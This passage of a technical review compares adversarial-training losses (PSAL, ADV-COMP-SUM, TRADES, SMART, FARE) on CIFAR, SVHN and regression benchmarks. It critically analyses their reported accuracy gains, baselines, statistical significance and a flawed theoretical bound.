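*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction in fine-tuning, where a network already trained on a large dataset continues training on a smaller one. The aim is to stop language models from overfitting the smaller dataset. Text has no pixels to perturb, so *SMART* alters the vectors that represent the words, by at most 0.00001 in each coordinate. The penalty is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over both directions, between the predictions on clean and altered inputs. For tasks with a single numerical output, it is the largest squared change in that output, the same quantity as PSAL's squared penalty for two classes.

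SMART raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. The gain also reflects a second part of SMART, which keeps the model's predictions close to those from earlier in training. The aim was better accuracy on ordinary text, so the result is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply a worst-case distance to CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable vectors, called embeddings. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image encoder. The method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_0$ to minimise

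$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \gamma} \|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

It needs no labels. It also needs no separate clean loss, because the ball contains the clean image and a low value therefore keeps the new embedding of that image close to the original one. If the new embedding of every image in the ball lies within $d$ of $\phi_0(x)$, an attacker can move the embedding at most $2d$ from its new clean value. The fixed target also removes the incentive to shrink the outputs, because embeddings near zero would be far from the original ones.

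Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for two passes through ImageNet, using ten-step PGD. They then put it into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of the model. On two captioning and two question-answering tasks, LLaVA's average score under attacks of 4/255 rose from 1.0 to 26.3, while its score on clean images fell from 76.2 to 65.0. With an encoder fine-tuned by adversarial training on ImageNet labels, LLaVA scored 24.0 under attack and 55.2 on clean images.

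## Measured accuracy in classification and regression

In the published experiments on PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM, models trained with either loss are more accurate than models trained with TRADES on both clean and attacked images. The gains under AutoAttack range from 0.24 to 1.12 percentage points. The experiments do not separate the effect of the score-change penalty from that of the new clean loss, and extra training images make a much larger difference than either.

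### The shared training recipe

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin et al. (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to find which training details matter. They set new records by combining large networks, SiLU activations and weight averaging. Awasthi et al. and Mao et al. adopted this recipe but changed the loss, and used TRADES with Gowal et al.'s setup as the baseline.

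Both groups used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with maximum-norm perturbations of up to 8/255 and no extra or generated images. Their networks are WideResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. In a name such as WRN-70-16, 70 is the number of layers and 16 is how many times wider they are than in the original design.

Both groups trained with batches of 1,024 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. Throughout training, they measured accuracy under perturbation on 1,024 held-out images and kept the weights with the highest robust accuracy. They trained each network three times and averaged the results. The two studies differ in the following settings.

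| Setting | PSAL | ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | Sum of $\rho$-logistic losses; $\rho$-exponential on CIFAR-100 | Comp-sum loss with $\tau = 0.4$ |
| $\rho$ | 1; 0.3 on CIFAR-100 | 1 |
| $\nu$ | 1; 6 on CIFAR-100 | 1 |
| Epochs | 800 | 400 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.4; 0.1 on CIFAR-100 | 0.4 |

### Results on three datasets

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs for AutoAttack. The PGD attack takes 40 steps.

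| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 85.34 | 57.90 | 57.05 ± 0.17 |
| | PSAL | 86.63 | 59.01 | 57.46 ± 0.12 |
| | ADV-COMP-SUM | 86.16 | 59.35 | 57.77 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 85.21 | 57.54 | 56.70 ± 0.14 |
| | PSAL | 86.71 | 58.68 | 57.13 ± 0.18 |
| | ADV-COMP-SUM | 85.59 | 58.92 | 57.41 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 84.33 | 55.92 | 55.19 ± 0.23 |
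| | PSAL | 86.07 | 57.12 | 55.66 ± 0.16 |
| | ADV-COMP-SUM | 84.50 | 57.28 | 55.79 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 60.56 | 31.39 | 29.93 ± 0.14 |
| | PSAL | 62.25 | 34.11 | 30.63 ± 0.10 |
| | ADV-COMP-SUM | 63.10 | 33.76 | 31.05 ± 0.15 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 93.03 | 61.01 | 57.84 ± 0.19 |
| | PSAL | 94.31 | 63.12 | 58.08 ± 0.15 |
| | ADV-COMP-SUM | 93.98 | 62.97 | 58.13 ± 0.12 |

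ADV-COMP-SUM and PSAL both beat TRADES in every column. ADV-COMP-SUM has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in all five settings, while PSAL has the highest clean accuracy in all but CIFAR-100. Retuning the penalty weight in TRADES would probably not have matched both gains, since changing that weight usually raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other.

With only three runs per method, some of the differences could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain ADV-COMP-SUM's AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 4.4 to 9.4 standard errors. PSAL's gain on CIFAR-100 is about 7 standard errors, but its gains on CIFAR-10 are only 2.9 to 3.4, close to the usual threshold for significance with so few runs.

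The SVHN gains under AutoAttack are below that threshold, at 1.7 standard errors for PSAL and 2.2 for ADV-COMP-SUM. Awasthi and colleagues measured SVHN accuracy on 5,000 randomly chosen test images, so PSAL's 0.24-point gain amounts to 12 images. ADV-COMP-SUM's 0.17-point gain in clean accuracy with the smallest network is also within the variation between runs.

### PGD and AutoAttack

The PGD attack in these tests maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Suppose one attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images and another on 38, with 35 in common. Together they fool it on 43, so the robust accuracy is 57%, compared with 60% and 62% for the attacks used separately.

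Of AutoAttack's two self-tuning versions of PGD, one maximises cross-entropy and the other maximises the difference-of-logits ratio,

$$\frac{\max_{y' \neq y} h(x',y') - h(x',y)}{h_{(1)}(x') - h_{(3)}(x')},$$

where $h_{(1)}$ and $h_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack's random search, called Square Attack, changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

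The score-change penalty encourages small scores, but smaller scores alone do not weaken the attack based on the difference-of-logits ratio, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves that ratio unchanged. They also do not weaken the 40-step PGD attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

AutoAttack finds more errors than PGD for every method, but the difference is larger for PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM than for the others. The table shows how many points higher accuracy is under PGD than under AutoAttack.

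| Dataset and network | TRADES | PSAL | ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 3.17 | 5.04 | 4.84 |

Much of the improvement under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. On CIFAR-100, PSAL leads TRADES by 2.72 points under PGD but by 0.70 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, its lead falls from 2.11 points to 0.24. ADV-COMP-SUM keeps about half of its PGD lead on the two CIFAR datasets and 15% on SVHN.

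Mild gradient masking is one possible explanation. The choice of weights may also contribute, because both groups used the same 40-step PGD attack to select them. But the TRADES runs presumably used this selection too, so it cannot easily explain why the gap is wider for the new losses.

The gaps are still far smaller than in clear cases of masking. In one such case, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART, which penalises misclassified images more strongly. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks, a gap of more than 10 points.

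Those stronger attacks included MultiTargeted, which runs a separate search for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues used it with 10 restarts of 200 steps each, together with two of AutoAttack's attacks. On two earlier robust networks, this combination gave accuracies within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. Testing PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM in a similar way would help establish whether their remaining gains are real, since some are only a few tenths of a point.

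### The effect of the loss and of the rest of the recipe

Gowal and colleagues compared three losses under their basic training settings, without extra data, on a WRN-28-10.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% |

Changing from adversarial training to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. The TRADES baseline in the 2023 studies reaches 55.19% robust accuracy with a network of the same size, which is 3.3 points higher. Most of that increase must come from changes other than the loss, such as the activation function and weight averaging. Replacing TRADES with PSAL adds 0.47 points, and replacing it with ADV-COMP-SUM adds 0.60.

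Network size also matters more than the change of loss. TRADES gains 1.86 points of accuracy under AutoAttack when the network grows from a WRN-28-10 (36 million parameters) to a WRN-70-16 (267 million). The new losses can partly make up for a smaller network. ADV-COMP-SUM on a WRN-34-20 (186 million parameters) reaches 57.41%, slightly more than TRADES on the WRN-70-16.

Network size complicates one comparison with other published methods. Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2020, reached 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10. Mao and colleagues note that ADV-COMP-SUM beats this by more than 1.2 points with a "slightly larger" network, the WRN-34-20, but that network's layers are twice as wide, which gives it roughly four times as many weights. With the WRN-28-10, which is closer in size to Wu and colleagues' network, ADV-COMP-SUM reaches 55.79%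 and PSAL 55.66%, both below 56.17%.

### The baseline's training budget

The two 2023 papers report identical TRADES figures in all five settings, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the same runs. If so, TRADES trained for a different number of epochs than at least one of the two methods, since PSAL used 800 and ADV-COMP-SUM used 400. Both papers say that TRADES used Gowal and colleagues' setup, but neither gives the number of epochs.

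Gowal and colleagues started from two default training budgets. Without extra data, they trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 78,000 weight updates. With extra data, they trained for the equivalent of 400 epochs with batches of 1,024, or about 19,500 updates. ADV-COMP-SUM has the same budget as the second default, and PSAL's 800 epochs come to about 39,000 updates.

If the TRADES baseline trained for 400 epochs, its comparison with ADV-COMP-SUM is fair, but PSAL had twice as much training as the baseline. If it trained for 200 epochs, both new methods processed more images than the baseline but with fewer weight updates. The default settings do not establish which epoch count is right, because Gowal and colleagues may have trained their final networks with other settings.

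The extra epochs may have helped PSAL, but they cannot explain all the results, because ADV-COMP-SUM trained for half as many epochs and was still more accurate under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting can also make longer training useless or harmful, although early stopping reduces this effect.

The 2023 baseline is at least not unusually weak. Gowal and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 57.20% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100 for training without extra data, and the baseline is only 0.15 and 0.10 points lower. Selection may explain part of this difference, since they trained two networks for each setting and reported the one that did better on held-out images.

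### Penalty weights below the theoretical minimum

For $n$ classes, the general derivation requires a penalty weight $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}/\rho$. All the experiments in the results tables use smaller weights.

| Method and dataset | $\rho$ | $\nu$ used | $\nu$ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAL, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PSAL, CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 6 | 33.2 |
| ADV-COMP-SUM, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1 | 1 | 3 |
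| ADV-COMP-SUM, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

The PSAL settings meet the weaker condition in the main text of Awasthi and colleagues, $\nu \ge 1/\rho$, which requires $\nu$ to be at least 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3.3 for CIFAR-100. But that condition does not guarantee the upper bound, as the four-class example showed, and PSAL's squared norm weakens the bound further.

The measured gains therefore do not support the consistency guarantees, which do not cover the losses used in training. Larger weights might not have improved accuracy, because in the linear examples a stronger penalty shrank the scores and could make a classifier ignore small groups of atypical inputs. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with the unsquared penalty and $\nu = 3$ would test whether a loss that meets the condition is also useful in practice.

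Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing $\rho$ by cross-validation but do not describe how they chose the values for each dataset. Mao and colleagues suggest that tuning $\rho$ and $\nu$ could improve their results.

### The clean loss and the penalty

PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM differ from TRADES in both the clean loss and the penalty. Separating the two effects would require training networks with every combination of clean loss and penalty.

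| Clean loss | Penalty on probabilities | Score-change penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | TRADES | ADV-COMP-SUM with $\tau = 1$, no figures given |
| Comp-sum, $\tau = 0.4$ | Not tested | ADV-COMP-SUM |
| Sum of $\rho$-logistic or $\rho$-exponential losses | Not tested | PSAL |

The most informative evidence about the source of ADV-COMP-SUM's gain is Mao and colleagues' remark, made without figures, that $\tau = 1$ gave similar results to $\tau = 0.4$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, the clean loss is ordinary cross-entropy, as in TRADES, so the two methods differ only in the penalty. If accuracy is similar, the score-change penalty probably accounts for most of the gain. But results described as similar could still differ by a few tenths of a point, which is a large part of the gain on CIFAR-10.

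There is no such indication for PSAL. Its sum loss treats a badly misclassified image differently than cross-entropy does. It also adds up nine or 99 terms, which changes the balance between the clean loss and the penalty. The higher clean accuracy could come from this change in balance, from the sum loss itself or from the score-change penalty.

Independent tests would also help. The two 2023 papers share three authors, and Zhong's dissertation is not a replication because it includes the same comparison of ADV-COMP-SUM with TRADES. No independent replication has been found, though one may exist.

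### Records with and without extra data

Awasthi et al. and Mao et al. claim state-of-the-art results only for training without extra or generated images. Additional images improve robust accuracy far more than either loss does. In 2020, Gowal et al. added unlabelled photographs to the training data and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. This raised their best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.20% to 65.88%, and the same approach raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.03% to 36.88%.

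The gap to the best models has grown since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17.5 points above ADV-COMP-SUM's best result. Leading robust models usually train on large numbers of generated images, so the difference is weak evidence about the loss functions.

A fairer way to compare losses is to measure each one's gain over TRADES within the same study. This is possible for two losses from earlier sections: ARoW, which puts more weight on less robust images, and NMSE, the 2025 penalty on relative scores. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with ranges where a study used several networks.

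| Loss | Dataset | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSAL | CIFAR-10 | 1.29 to 1.74 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| ADV-COMP-SUM | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| ARoW | CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| NMSE | CIFAR-10 | 2.96 | 0.10 |
| PSAL | CIFAR-100 | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| ADV-COMP-SUM | CIFAR-100 | 2.54 | 1.12 |
| NMSE | CIFAR-100 | 1.26 | 0.82 |

The smooth adversarial losses are among several that improve on TRADES by about one percentage point or less under AutoAttack. The table is not a reliable way to rank them, because the TRADES baseline differs between studies and a weaker baseline is easier to improve on. TRADES reached 54.31% in the ARoW study and 53.73% in the NMSE study, compared with 55.19% to 57.05% in the 2023 studies. Some of ARoW's gain also comes from label smoothing.

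Penalising score changes does not always raise clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues' one-step penalty on raw scores lowered it, but their loss also included the adversarial training loss on altered images, which PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM omit.

### Adversarial regression

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression*, adapted the smooth adversarial loss to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The target is the worst squared error in the perturbation ball. With one output $h(x)$ and a true value $y$, an alteration increases the squared error by

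$$(h(x')-y)^2 - (h(x)-y)^2 = \big(h(x')-h(x)\big)\big(h(x')+h(x)-2y\big).$$

If predictions and true values all lie between $-B$ and $B$, the second factor is at most $4B$ in absolute value. The worst squared error is therefore at most the clean squared error plus $\nu$ times the largest change in the prediction, if $\nu \ge 4B$.

The paper gives the condition as $\nu \ge 3B$ because the second factor in its derivation contains $+y$ where it should have $-2y$. An example shows that $3B$ is too small. Let $B = 1$ and $y = -1$, and suppose a perturbation raises the prediction from 0.9 to 1. The squared error rises from 3.61 to 4, but the clean error plus three times the change in the prediction is only 3.91. Using four times the change gives 4.01, which is enough in this case.

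The training loss allows other clean losses $L$ in place of the squared error:

$$L(h,x,y) + \nu \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} |h(x') - h(x)| .$$

Mao and colleagues tested the penalty with the squared loss and with the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of outliers. For a prediction error $r$, the Huber loss is $r^2/2$ if $|r| \le \delta$ and $\delta|r| - \delta^2/2$ otherwise. They set $\delta$ to 0.2 and the penalty weight to 1, and compared both versions with adversarial training on the squared loss.

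The regression experiment used linear models and two datasets, one on wheat breeding and one on diabetes. It is cleaner than the experiments with neural networks because the largest change in a linear model's prediction under the maximum norm is exactly $\gamma\|w\|_1$, as with two-class linear classifiers. PGD is therefore unnecessary, and a standard solver can minimise the convex objective. With the squared loss and the unsquared penalty, the method is the lasso, a long-established form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

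The table gives clean and robust mean squared errors, averaged over five runs. Each row uses the same radius for training and testing.

| Dataset | $\gamma$ | Adversarial training: clean, robust | Squared loss plus penalty: clean, robust | Huber loss plus penalty: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.001 | 1.28, 1.32 | 1.28, 1.32 | 1.30, 1.34 |
| Wheat | 0.005 | 1.30, 1.53 | 1.26, 1.46 | 1.03, 1.12 |
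| Wheat | 0.01 | 1.30, 1.78 | 1.22, 1.62 | 0.97, 1.01 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 2.53, 2.57 | 1.24, 1.26 | 1.31, 1.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 1.12, 1.18 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.82 |

The penalised losses match or beat adversarial training in every case except on wheat at the smallest radius, where the Huber version is slightly worse. The largest improvement on wheat is at $\gamma = 0.01$, where the Huber version cuts the robust error from 1.78 to 1.01. At the same $\gamma$, the squared loss improves the clean error by no more than about one standard deviation and the robust error by slightly more.

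On the diabetes data at $\gamma = 0.01$, the paper's table shows that the squared-loss version improves the two errors by 0.09 and 0.11. The text overstates this result, describing both improvements as "more than 0.5%", although these are squared errors, not percentages. The differences at $\gamma = 0.001$ are much larger, at 1.29 and 1.31.

Stronger regularisation may explain much of the improvement. The radius sets the strength of the penalty as well as the size of the attack, and on the diabetes data even adversarial training has a much lower clean error at larger radii. At the smallest radius, its error may be high simply because the weights are too large. Tuning each method's regularisation strength separately would make the comparison fairer.

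The Huber version also has a stronger penalty relative to its clean loss. At a prediction error of 1, the squared loss has a slope of 2 and the Huber loss has a slope of 0.2, so the penalty can shrink the weights much more at the same $\nu$. The wheat results at $\gamma = 0.01$ fit this explanation. If prediction errors are roughly normally distributed, the gap between clean and robust error implies that an attacker can move the prediction by about 0.23 after adversarial training, but by only about 0.025 with the Huber version.

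A model that made the same prediction for every input would be unaffected by attacks, so its clean and robust errors would be equal. The tables do not include the error of always predicting the average, so it is unclear how much the Huber model learned from the wheat data.
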